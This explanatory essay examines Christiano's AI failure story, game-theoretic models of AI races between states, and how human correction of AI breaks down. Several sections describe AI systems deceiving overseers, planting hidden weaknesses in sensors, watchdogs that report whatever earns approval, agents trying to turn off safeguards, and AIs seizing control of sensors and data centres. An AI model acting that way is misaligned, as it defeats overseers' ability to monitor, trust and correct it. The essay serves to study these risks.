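*Catastrophe through Chaos* moves at about the same speed as Christiano's story and involves much the same rivalry, but its characters treat failures very differently. Christiano's characters stop using carelessly trained systems because everyone knows that those systems will betray them. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, developers regularly catch their AI agents trying to deceive them or turn off safeguards, but keep using the agents because they are so good at coding. The agents therefore don't have to hide this behavior very well.

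In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) argues that writers have neglected even more foolish failures. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Most takeover stories, he says, are about whether a very intelligent machine could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation. He would like more of them to be about whether a moderately intelligent machine could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly to new dangers. In one of his examples, human sympathisers help such a machine slowly develop a supervirus and document some of the work on public blogs. The people who care have no power to stop it, and the people with power are busy or think the concern is overblown.

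Two of Kendiukhov's other examples concern the competitiveness condition. In one, an official tells an AI company to turn off its safety filters because they are hurting the country's industry. In the other, developers don't use an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2%. Christiano's society would probably pay the 2%, which put a country only eleven days behind in the invented example above, but Kendiukhov's society refuses. Both of his examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate how much worse people might behave without showing that they would.

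As evidence, Kendiukhov lists real blunders. At OpenAI, a coding error once reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team found out only when training had finished, because they had been asleep. A director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it deleting messages. These incidents are good evidence that experts can be careless, since both failures were obvious to anyone who looked. We learn less from them about whether people would repair a failure once they had seen it, which is the kind of competence Christiano assumes.

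### Whether assuming competence makes a stronger test

A defender of the story can reply that its flattering picture of society makes it harder for optimists to dismiss, since they can't blame the ending on lazy regulators. This is a good answer to someone who expects ordinary regulation to solve the problem.

The reply does not show that a less competent society would fail in the same way, because some of the competence in this story makes matters worse. The repairs remove the failures that people can detect, which keeps everyone calm and leaves the hidden failures in place. A less competent society might suffer a terrible drone attack early on and be frightened into shutting the factories down while it still could.

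Some of Kendiukhov's readers had similar ideas. One imagined an internet so full of scams, viruses and sabotaged code that chip production mostly stopped, and large-scale AI development with it. Another hoped for a near miss with severe damage that would make organisations much more careful. Kendiukhov agreed that most futures in which humanity survives probably include something like this.

Hobbhahn does not expect a warning shot to have that effect. A reader objected that AI would very probably cause significant loss of life before the end of his scenario, and that this would change how people behaved. Hobbhahn answered that even severe loss of life would seem small compared with the benefits of AI at the time. The reader thought a few dozen deaths in a single incident would be enough to raise the alarm, but admitted that the political response was hard to predict. French voters have continued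 to support nuclear power despite its accidents, whereas Germans and Italians have not. Since voters can disagree that much about one technology, a less competent society might or might not stop in time, and Christiano's story does not settle the question.

The society in Christiano's story is also competent in a rather narrow sense. It anticipates and regulates any harm that its forecasts can show, but it never insists on understanding the machines while that is still practical. Christiano told a reader that people could have avoided the outcome in many ways, such as putting more forward-looking people in charge of institutions, making deals in advance, or having a sufficiently competent world government. The story therefore describes the failure of a society that is very good at fixing problems, and a society equally good at foresight might have avoided it.

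How competent society turns out to be also affects what is worth doing now. If Kendiukhov is right, there may be easy improvements, such as getting companies to use safety techniques they already have. Those improvements would do little for the people in Christiano's story, who already use everything they know how to build. Christiano did not set out to write a story in which alignment research done years ahead is especially valuable. He suspected it would be only if AI progressed much faster than in his story, or if society responded much worse.

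## Why no state halts alone: the story's claim and models of races

Partway through *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people still understand the automated economy well enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts work out what the machines are doing. Many people find the situation very frightening, but they carry on because a state that halted alone would have to resign itself to military irrelevance. Its leaders can use their AI systems to get good forecasts of what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not.

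The economic part of such a forecast is hardly in doubt. If two equal economies both double every year and one then stands still for three years, the other ends up eight times as large. The military effect of that lead is much less certain, because nobody has fought a war with these weapons. The forecast for carrying on looks fine because people have already changed course to avoid any disaster it could show.

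### Armies that have never fought

Besides the recent trend that Christiano cited, a plausible reason for the peace in the story is that neither government knows how a war would go. While the two sides keep pace, neither has a large enough lead to justify risking war. A state that halted would give its rival such a lead, so the fear of war is another reason to continue.

Because of the peace, the automated forces have also fought only simulated enemies in war games. A real opponent could attack communications and factories in ways the games' designers never thought of, and simulations can't establish whether the machines would keep obeying their owners. A state that halts would therefore give up an army that its leaders regard as their protection, though no one knows how well it would protect them.

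### A game between two states

In a simple game, two states each decide whether to halt or continue without knowing what the other will do. The table shows invented payoffs for one state, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival halts | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The state halts | 3 | 0 |
| The state continues | 4 | 2 |

A state that continues gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival halts, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival continues. Continuing is better in both cases, so both states continue and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by halting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will halt still does best by continuing.

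If the automated systems also endanger their owner, so that continuing alone is worth only 2.5, a state that expects its rival to halt prefers to halt too. Both halting is then stable, but so is both continuing, because a state that halts alone still gets 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Other names are coordination game and trust dilemma.

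How sure must a state be before it halts? If it thinks its rival will halt with probability p, halting is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth

2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p.

Halting is better when p is above 0.8, so a state should halt if it is more than 80% sure that the other will.

The danger should also lower the payoff when both states continue, because each then faces its own dangerous systems and its rival's. If that payoff falls from 2 to 1, a state needs to be only two-thirds sure that its rival will halt. In the extreme case, a runaway system anywhere kills everyone, so every state gets 0 unless both halt. A state then loses nothing by halting, whatever its rival does.

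Judged by its ending, Christiano's story is close to this extreme case, since the machines leave people dead or powerless. But the people in it think they are playing the prisoner's dilemma. They have fixed every failure they could detect, and they don't clearly see the harm as long as things stay on track. Some may not see a dilemma, since anyone who values the new homes and products above a joint halt would want both countries to continue.

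### Beliefs about danger and about the rival

Commentators disagree about which game describes the AI race. The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, from 2026, quotes two pessimists. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for a safety treaty fanciful. He thought any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave it behind for good, and that it would be too easy to break out of an agreement. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligent AI amounts to firing it. A country that refrains from building one would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

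The post's author answers with a simple model. If nobody builds the AI, both sides get 0. The winner of a race gains W and the loser loses the same amount, unless the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both sides suffer a loss of D. Call the probability of that q. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once

q > W / (W + D).

Above this threshold, the game is a stag hunt. Ash's threshold of 50% is right if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

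How much a country fears losing does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much assurance the country needs. With the same payoffs, a state should pause only if its confidence in its rival exceeds (1 − q)W / qD. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that puts the risk at 12% must be about 81% sure of its rival, while one that puts it at 20% need be only 44% sure. Ash's worry therefore still applies near the threshold, where a little doubt about the other side is enough to keep a state racing. The author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

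One reader of the post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader might therefore race even when the country would do better to pause.

Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good for a competitor, even from a selfish point of view. Companies and governments are going fast and call it a race, which suggests they believe the prize is worth having, but they could be wrong.

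Verification can change the game by making each side surer of the other and reducing what a cheat can gain. Suppose both countries have halted, and one secretly restarts an economy that doubles every year. If inspectors catch it after a month, its economy has grown by about 6%, and the other country can restart its own factories. If they need a year, the cheat's economy has doubled. Idle factories make a halt in Christiano's story easier to reverse than Ash's argument allows, at least while growth is this slow. Once an economy doubles every month, a month's delay in detection is as bad as a year's delay was before. Inspectors can also be wrong, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI, lists false findings among the things that could make such agreements harder. A false alarm might lead a government to restart its factories when nobody had cheated.

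### Models of a choice between racing and restraint

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the starkest formal version of Christiano's claim. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure, and competition pushes both states towards the lowest feasible level of safety. The paper also predicts that AI systems will outgrow people's ability to verify what they do, much as in the story. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so no danger, however great, could give a state a reason to pause. The formula reflects what the leaders in the story pay attention to, but omits the catastrophe that happens to them.

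Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the missing cost. They work at RAND, an American research organisation. In their model two countries are developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c when the technology arrives. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, which is below one half. The gain from accelerating alone is therefore

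(0.5 − x)(A − B).

In an invented example, first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, an expected gain of 2. If the shared loss is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is more than 2, they are in a coordination game.

Abraham and her colleagues then let the countries earn returns in each round before the technology arrives, which suits Christiano's story because the boom brings returns long before anything goes wrong. Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so that the countries earn returns for an average of nine rounds first. If racing ahead of a cautious rival earns only 0.5 more per round than joint caution, that adds 4.5 to the temptation. Joint caution is then stable only if the shared cost exceeds 6.5, instead of 2.

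Repeated play often helps people cooperate, since each can threaten to punish the other later. In one version of the RAND model, each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. When the technology is likely to be a long way off, this works as long as joint caution is better for each country per round than joint acceleration. Christiano's characters would probably judge joint acceleration better, because the boom has made them richer, so threatening to return to it would not deter anyone.

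The RAND model gives both countries the same beliefs and guarantees that exactly one of them will succeed, so it cannot show what happens when one government is frightened and the other is not. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) likewise concludes that adding cumulative existential risks to such games could create conditions for cooperation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race also makes war between great powers more likely, because a state about to lose everything has little reason to wait. They see a trust dilemma in which cooperation is the better strategy.

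### Could a state gain by pausing alone?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Christiano's. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. They express the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

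Their formulas give two thresholds. Above the lower one, a joint pause is stable, and above the higher one, a state should pause even if its rival is racing. The table shows both thresholds for two states that are exactly level.

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Joint pause is stable above | Pausing alone pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
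| Winner takes all | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 70% of that | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A government that thought human extinction more than nine times as bad as victory was good would thus pause alone in all three cases. But this result depends on what Roussel and his colleagues mean by a pause. A state that pauses in their model is still developing AI, slowly and safely, and can still win. In the first row it has about an 18% chance against a racing rival, and if it wins, it averts the catastrophe. Christiano's state would leave its factories idle while its experts studied them, and would have almost no chance of winning. If that chance is zero, then in a winner-takes-all race the state never benefits from pausing alone, however bad the catastrophe, because the rival's victory is just as dangerous and the state has given up its own.

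The model does better on joint pauses. It also includes a case that the symmetric game leaves out, in which the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. One state pauses alone in this case, but the danger remains because the laggard may win.

### How much safety rivals give up

A government can also stay in the race and decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of this choice. Each team has some skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

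In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when differences in skill can matter as much as differences in safety.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
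|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less enmity makes every race safer, while adding teams makes the races in these examples more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge can also be harmful. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind also takes more risks. Each government in Christiano's story presumably learns a good deal about the other's strength from the forecasts, which puts them in the bottom row.

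This complicates the hope that openness will calm a race. Inspectors who check whether a rival has halted may also learn how close it is, which could make a government less careful if the agreement collapsed. The model can't be used to weigh this danger against the benefits of inspection, because in it one team always wins and the teams can't all stop.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models states that can wait until they have learned to use a technology more safely. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners because it has little other hope of winning. Helping it catch up would then reduce the danger to everyone, so a narrow race can be safer than one with a clear leader. Armstrong and his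 colleagues found instead that a close rival makes the leader less careful. The results differ because states in the 2022 model can wait and learn.

They also found that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the overall risk, or even increase it. In a hypothetical example, every government refuses to use a weapon that has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Engineers reduce the chance to 15%, and one government decides that this is safe enough to use the weapon, so the actual risk rises from zero to 15%. Something similar happens in Christiano's story, where repairs make the systems look reliable enough to use everywhere, including in the army.

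### When it helps to regulate a race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when rules would improve on what competitors do by themselves. They modelled a population of developers who race each other and tend to copy whoever does well. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything. When the race is short and the prize is large, the outcome depends on two thresholds.

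If everyone is unsafe, developers win prizes s times as fast but keep only a share 1 − p of them. They would do better if everyone were safe whenever s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

But they keep copying the unsafe developers until the risk is higher still:

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from how rivals share the prize. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If opponents are evenly mixed, the unsafe developer averages three-quarters of the prize, three times the safe developer's one-quarter.

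If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would gain from safety but nobody chooses it, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation holds back useful innovation, and above 78% developers are careful without it. In a very long race, developers can even be more cautious than is good for society. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) warns that there is little data on a technology's risks early in its life, so a regulator who punishes all unsafe work may be over-regulating without knowing it.

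These thresholds should not guide policy on the machines in Christiano's story. If unchecked development were five times as fast as careful development, the first threshold would rise to 80%, and rules would be inadvisable under the model at a 70% risk of disaster. This is because developers in the model lose only their winnings in a disaster. Han and his colleagues found that their results held when competitors shared the setback, but losing winnings is still far less serious than human extinction. Their developers also learn from many races, while the people in the story have only one. The model is still relevant to the story because it shows that competitors can keep choosing the unsafe option long after it has stopped being good for them as a group.

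*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most existing models cover arms races and winner-take-all contests. In the 2021 story, states instead gain or lose power year by year, and no single win settles the contest. The RAND model with returns in every round comes closest to this.

### People and AI systems as players

Formal models assume that players work out their best move, while simulation games let people make the decisions. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies that are developing advanced AI. *Multipolar Trap*, a summary of research on such problems, reports a study of 43 of these games from 2020 to 2024, in which racing was the default outcome. This shows that people can end up racing even when they have time to discuss it. It is weaker evidence about governments, since the players know they are in a game about AI rivalry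 and their countries are not at risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a more controlled test and analysed the choices of 338 people. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices also gave a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

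The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. People were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, although this effect was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so other experiments need to confirm them.

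If the findings hold up, they count against the idea that states will stop racing once they believe the danger is great enough. In the models, a high enough risk changes the best move, but people in the experiment paid more attention to their rival's last move than to the risk. However, the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, and the two players, unlike governments, could not negotiate a halt.

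Leaders in the 2021 story would also ask their AI systems what to do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a study in which leading AI models played the same kind of race and chose more extreme strategies than people did. In one prisoner's dilemma from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a user posing as a defence minister asked whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limiting them, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration. A single scenario is weak evidence of how either model usually behaves, but it shows that two governments could ask different systems the same question and get opposite advice.

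### A pause brokered by AI

One reader of the 2021 story asked why governments don't at least try to halt development together while people still understand enough to do so. The reader suggested that AI negotiators could try to broker an international agreement to stop development until people understood the technology better, and that AI-designed systems could handle surveillance and enforcement. The reader asked whether anything made this infeasible.

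Christiano did not think so. He said that it might be the easiest way to avoid this failure, though it was not the intervention he was most focused on. He also thought it was an important way for advance preparation to help, and one of the main benefits of understanding alignment and anticipating problems correctly.

His answer limits the claim about military irrelevance to a state that halts alone. It also gives warnings about alignment a practical use. A government that takes them seriously may move from a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would cheat on any agreement if it could, to a stag hunt, in which it would cooperate if assured that the other side would too.

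The problem is that the negotiators and inspectors would be the same kind of AI as the others in the story. An agreement that satisfied both governments while factories ran in secret would win as much approval from people as a genuine one.

A complete halt, however, is much easier to check than limits on a running economy. Human inspectors can see that a machine is switched off, that no trucks are leaving and that the power lines are dead, even if they have no idea what the machine is for. They would need far more help from AI to enforce an agreement that let the factories run within limits. But a halt is also the agreement that would require people to give up the most.

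Inspectors would still need to know where all the factories are. Many are in sparsely populated regions, and machines built most of the later ones. People could compile a reliable list early in the boom, while they still understand what is being built, but hardly anyone wants to stop then. If they wait until more people want to stop, they may have to get the list from the machines.

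## Where human correction stops working

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people gradually lose the ability to correct mistakes without ever deciding to give up control. Most of them are healthier, better educated and happier than before while this happens. By the time disaster comes, they can no longer prevent it.

### What people can still do at each stage

People can stop the boom while they still understand it, but no state will do so alone. Christiano compares their situation to riding a train that is already moving too fast to jump off and gets noticeably faster every month.

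People then lose control of the monitoring. They used to design better and better systems to watch for problems, but the work becomes too sophisticated for them and AI takes it over. Machines build and install the cameras and the network that carries the recordings. AI systems also run the checks that would stop someone from raising a private army. People have excellent AI tutors to explain what is going on, but they learn very slowly compared with the pace of the automated economy.

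At this stage, humans can still order another layer of cameras, change course when a forecast shows trouble, and stop any AI whose attempt to seize power would cause visible harm. But they can't check that the new cameras work as promised. Christiano told a reader that the AIs that build and defend the sensors deliberately leave weaknesses that help attackers who will keep up the appearance that all is well. These AIs lose nothing by doing so, because the weaknesses will never appear in any report.

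People train AI watchdogs to find dangers and explain them. For a time this works, and people make real changes in response. But a watchdog that earns approval for finding something scary will report something scary whether or not anything is wrong. Some warnings were always bogus, and gradually they all become meaningless.

As an invented example, suppose 10 out of 1,000 factories hide something dangerous. An early watchdog flags 9 of those 10, along with 50 harmless ones. A flagged factory then has about a 15% chance of being dangerous, up from 1% before the warning, and engineers have only 59 factories to search. A later watchdog can tell a frightening story about any factory, so it flags all 1,000. The chance that a flagged factory is dangerous stays at 1%, and the warnings no longer help engineers decide which factories to search.

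Asking AI auditors for a second opinion doesn't help, because their answers don't depend on the facts. Some always report that there is no problem, while more sceptical ones always report that there is but say they can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. People can still follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain, but they can't tell what it is for.

Christiano says an aligned watchdog would explain to people, as well as it could, how the sensors might fail and advise them on how to prevent it.

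Finally, AI systems take over the sensors and the data centres without leaving a trace in any report, and people can do nothing more. When a reader asked how bad this ending was meant to be, Christiano described two likely outcomes. The AI systems might kill people incidentally while taking over the sensors, because killing them is probably the easiest way to deal with them. Or they might spend a negligible share of their resources keeping people alive and happy but powerless.

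### The point of no return

The point of no return is the point after which people can no longer correct the course of events. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held about three weeks after he posted the story, Christiano said that its timing depends on who would be trying to change course. If nobody does anything differently, it could come well before advanced AI, because the outcome was always inevitable. If people somehow found unprecedented political will, he thought the economy would most likely be growing by more than 100% a year before they reached the point of no return.

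The people in the story act on dangers they can recognise, so human correction most plausibly stops working when they can no longer tell true warnings from false ones. Until then, a watchdog could in principle describe the coming seizure of control convincingly enough for both governments to halt together. Afterwards, people might still be able to switch the machines off, but nothing they could learn would persuade them to.

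With far more political will, people could turn back somewhat later. If the machines still obeyed, people might halt everything out of fear, without knowing which warnings were true. Christiano doesn't say when the machines would stop obeying, but he describes everything as "totally out of our hands" well before the seizure, so this extra time may be short.

AI systems seize control only at the end of the story because people avoid any disaster that their forecasts can show. These precautions leave basically no chance of a visible disaster while the sensors still work. A takeover can succeed only if the reports still look perfect, which requires sensors that nobody can check and warnings that nobody believes. It can't serve as a warning shot because nobody is left in a position to respond. Christiano writes that the takeover doesn't even surprise experts.

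The point of no return is also different from the point at which AI systems become able to take over. In his February 2023 talk, Christiano said that even his optimistic futures include a time when AI systems could together take over. In those futures, people wait until they are confident the systems would not try. People in the 2021 story don't wait, because anyone who waited alone would fall behind.

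### Why people can't take the work back

In the December 2021 AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked Christiano why people couldn't take work back from AI systems that were doing it badly. Christiano asked him to imagine 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability, as if every person had ten bad employees.

People would struggle to replace AI systems because nobody else could do the work as efficiently, and they may also be unsure whether things are going badly. A business owner can replace an employee who embezzles money, but AI systems might seize the machinery people would need to replace them. Christiano expected that, unless people were very careful, AI would also be running most of the militaries that mattered, so it could stop anyone who tried to take back control.

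Christiano expected people to make little effort to resist, and he didn't think war was the most likely result. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions somehow never lead to anything. This person doesn't know whom to talk to, what is happening on the ground, or whom to hold accountable. Christiano thought violent conflict was more likely if people were really unhappy and pushed back.

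Filan then asked why people would keep using the story's fix, judging systems over longer and longer periods, when it predictably left room for a terrible outcome. Christiano compared it to extending the period covered by an employee's performance reviews. Each extension solves every problem seen so far. Eventually the owner is reviewing several years of a system's work, and nothing bad the system has done has taken longer than that to discover.

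The remaining danger is a deception longer or more elaborate than any people have seen. Christiano said running this risk isn't obviously silly, because whether such a deception is possible is a complicated empirical question. People who worried about it might also have nothing clear to ask for except using less AI, which could be very expensive. He expected others to reply that if they held back, someone else would do the same thing even worse.

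Like the penalties for the factory's AI, a longer review cannot deter a fraud that the owner never discovers. It also cannot deter one that the owner discovers only after losing control of the reviews. The longer review therefore prevents the deceptions that people could have recovered from, but not the irreversible ones.

### The argument about sensors

At the end of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano explains why people couldn't have saved themselves by building better sensors. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

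1. People can use their existing sensors to design or protect new ones, but only by optimising something they can already measure.
2. To detect a new kind of danger, people must therefore recognise it themselves, either by thinking ahead or by picking out the true warnings.
3. People recognise new dangers slowly.
4. The automated world changes faster and faster.
5. Therefore, new dangers eventually appear much faster than people can improve their sensors to detect them.

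The conclusion is alarming only if AI systems will exploit what the sensors miss. If the systems were trying to help, people could be safe without keeping up with them.

The first premise is the most open to challenge, because AI systems may know things that no camera shows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a model that predicts what cameras will record. Some futures look great on camera but are catastrophically bad, and the model may know, for example, that somebody will tamper with the camera. If people could train the model to report such facts honestly, they could ask it whether to trust a camera without foreseeing every way of corrupting the camera.

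ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difficulty with two cases. In one, a diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera, so the footage is identical. An honest question-answering system would translate what the model knows and give a different answer in each case. But training might instead produce a system that works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and that system would say the diamond is safe both times. The two systems can agree on every example that people can label correctly, so good scores on those examples don't show which one the training has produced.

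ARC offered prizes for solutions to the problem, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* described as unsolved in the worst case. For every training method ARC's researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the model would give a bad answer despite having the knowledge to give a better one. They added that such cases may or may not arise in practice. The first premise therefore depends on a research problem that people might solve, and if they did, the argument would fail.

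Under the second premise, AI systems could do much of the inventing by proposing thousands of new ways to detect trouble. People would only have to tell the good proposals from those that merely looked good. This is usually easier than inventing them, but people have already failed to make the same distinction with the watchdogs' warnings.

Current research provides some evidence for the third premise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI, describes mostly automated researchers producing new results that people must then work to understand. His example is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the power of quantum computers. Mathematicians can take their time over a proof because it doesn't change while they study it, but machines that keep rebuilding a sensor network may replace one version before people finish studying it.

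As for the fourth premise, Christiano pointed out in the AXRP interview that human output once took 10,000 years or more to double and now takes about 20. He thought growth had stopped accelerating partly because people need decades to adapt to change and to raise and train more people. AI systems would not have this limit. His best guess was that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in only one to five years, though he called himself more of a hobbyist than an expert on such questions.

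How badly people fall behind depends on how much faster the number of new machine designs grows than the number people can study. Suppose people can study all 1,000 designs that appear this year, and can study 10% more each year. If the number of new designs doubles every year, people can study only 17% of them after three years and 5% after five. If the number grows by 20% a year instead, people can still study 65% after five.

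However, people only need to study the dangerous designs, and a watchdog that flagged 59 factories out of 1,000 would keep this manageable for much longer. In the story, the speed of the automated world is fatal only because the watchdogs have stopped helping.

### Whether a rival AI would expose the plot

Christiano said the AI systems in the story would be fighting each other all the time, mostly in ordinary ways, such as the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King competing for customers. A reader therefore asked why some inspector AI couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras.

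Christiano answered that it could if people could understand its demonstration. But then they would hardly need rivalry between AI systems, since they would already be training some systems to explain risks. So the plan must not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might depend on processes that people don't understand. Testing these could be enormously expensive without intuitive leaps that machines can make and humans can't. He admitted that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default expectation.

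The story's assumption that no AI watchdog successfully warns people is demanding, because a whistleblower wouldn't have to explain the whole plan. It could predict that a particular camera was about to show a false picture, and someone could go and check. One confirmed prediction wouldn't prove a worldwide plot, but it would give people a reason to trust that watchdog over the others. The story avoids this problem if the AIs don't exploit weaknesses in the cameras until the end, because an unused weakness looks much like an ordinary bug.

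A potential whistleblower would also have to consider what the other systems were likely to do. In his 2023 talk, Christiano compared this to a human coup. While people are in control, each system behaves well because it can expect the others to stop it if it rebels alone. This protection weakens as people lose control, because a system that expects the others to rebel no longer has that reason to hold back. A war could trigger the shift by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A few early defections could also trigger it, if other systems took them as a sign that people were losing control.

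In the 2021 story, the systems' goals also conflict less than one might expect. Each system aims to make events look good to people, so a world in which every report looks perfect would satisfy all of them. Christiano had no strong view on whether they would explicitly coordinate to bring it about.

### Whether AI could solve alignment in time

Another reader asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having AI advisers propose training methods and criticise each other's proposals. Christiano replied that they do, and that they train the systems in the story with such methods, or with better ones that people have thought of by then. He assumes in the story that these methods fail, but doesn't say how.

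Christiano thought success was more likely in reality than in the story. He expected events to become incomprehensible eventually, even with several years of rapid change and a competent society. But he thought there would more likely be enough time beforehand for AI systems to solve alignment or help people move to a safer world order. In the AXRP interview, he said AI systems would be doing almost all the alignment work before the end.

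*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is less hopeful. It argues that alignment could very possibly be about as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that researchers have little evidence to rule this out. AI systems might manage an effort of that size quickly, but people would still have to judge whether the resulting method worked. They could judge this much better while they still understood the watchdogs' explanations.

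Christiano agrees that slower change would help a great deal, because people would have more time and would understand more of what they were monitoring. Some AI developers now want the option of slowing down. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

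More time helps only if people use it, and in *AMA* Christiano doubted that they would. When asked why humanity would go extinct if AI caused it, he gave a best guess that resembled the 2021 story but without the complicated seizure of the sensors. The watchdogs would give fairly good arguments that things were going wrong. People would fix the obvious problems, but institutions would fail to respond intelligently to the slightly less obvious ones, even as everyone yelled about them. He said the response to COVID-19 had made him more pessimistic. He had thought there was a moderate chance that society would show exceptional competence once a problem was doing massive damage and had many people's attention, but he found the response about average.

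## How the 2021 story differs from the 2019 account

Before the 2021 story, Christiano described two other ways for people to lose control of AI in *What failure looks like*, dated 17 March 2019. In the slow one, goals that are easy to measure gradually come to steer society. In the sudden one, AI systems that have been seeking influence fail together during a crisis. He thought that if people deployed AI widely without solving intent alignment, these failures were more realistic than the stereotyped catastrophe in which a powerful and malicious machine takes its creators by surprise.

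### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's first example is a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is little use if the campaigner instead wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. The campaigner has to understand why one choice would lead to a better society than the other.

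Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. This gap can do damage even without AI. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures influenced officers' promotion and pay. Cities became much safer at first, but officers began to under-report crimes. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers told interviewers the real fall was about 40%.

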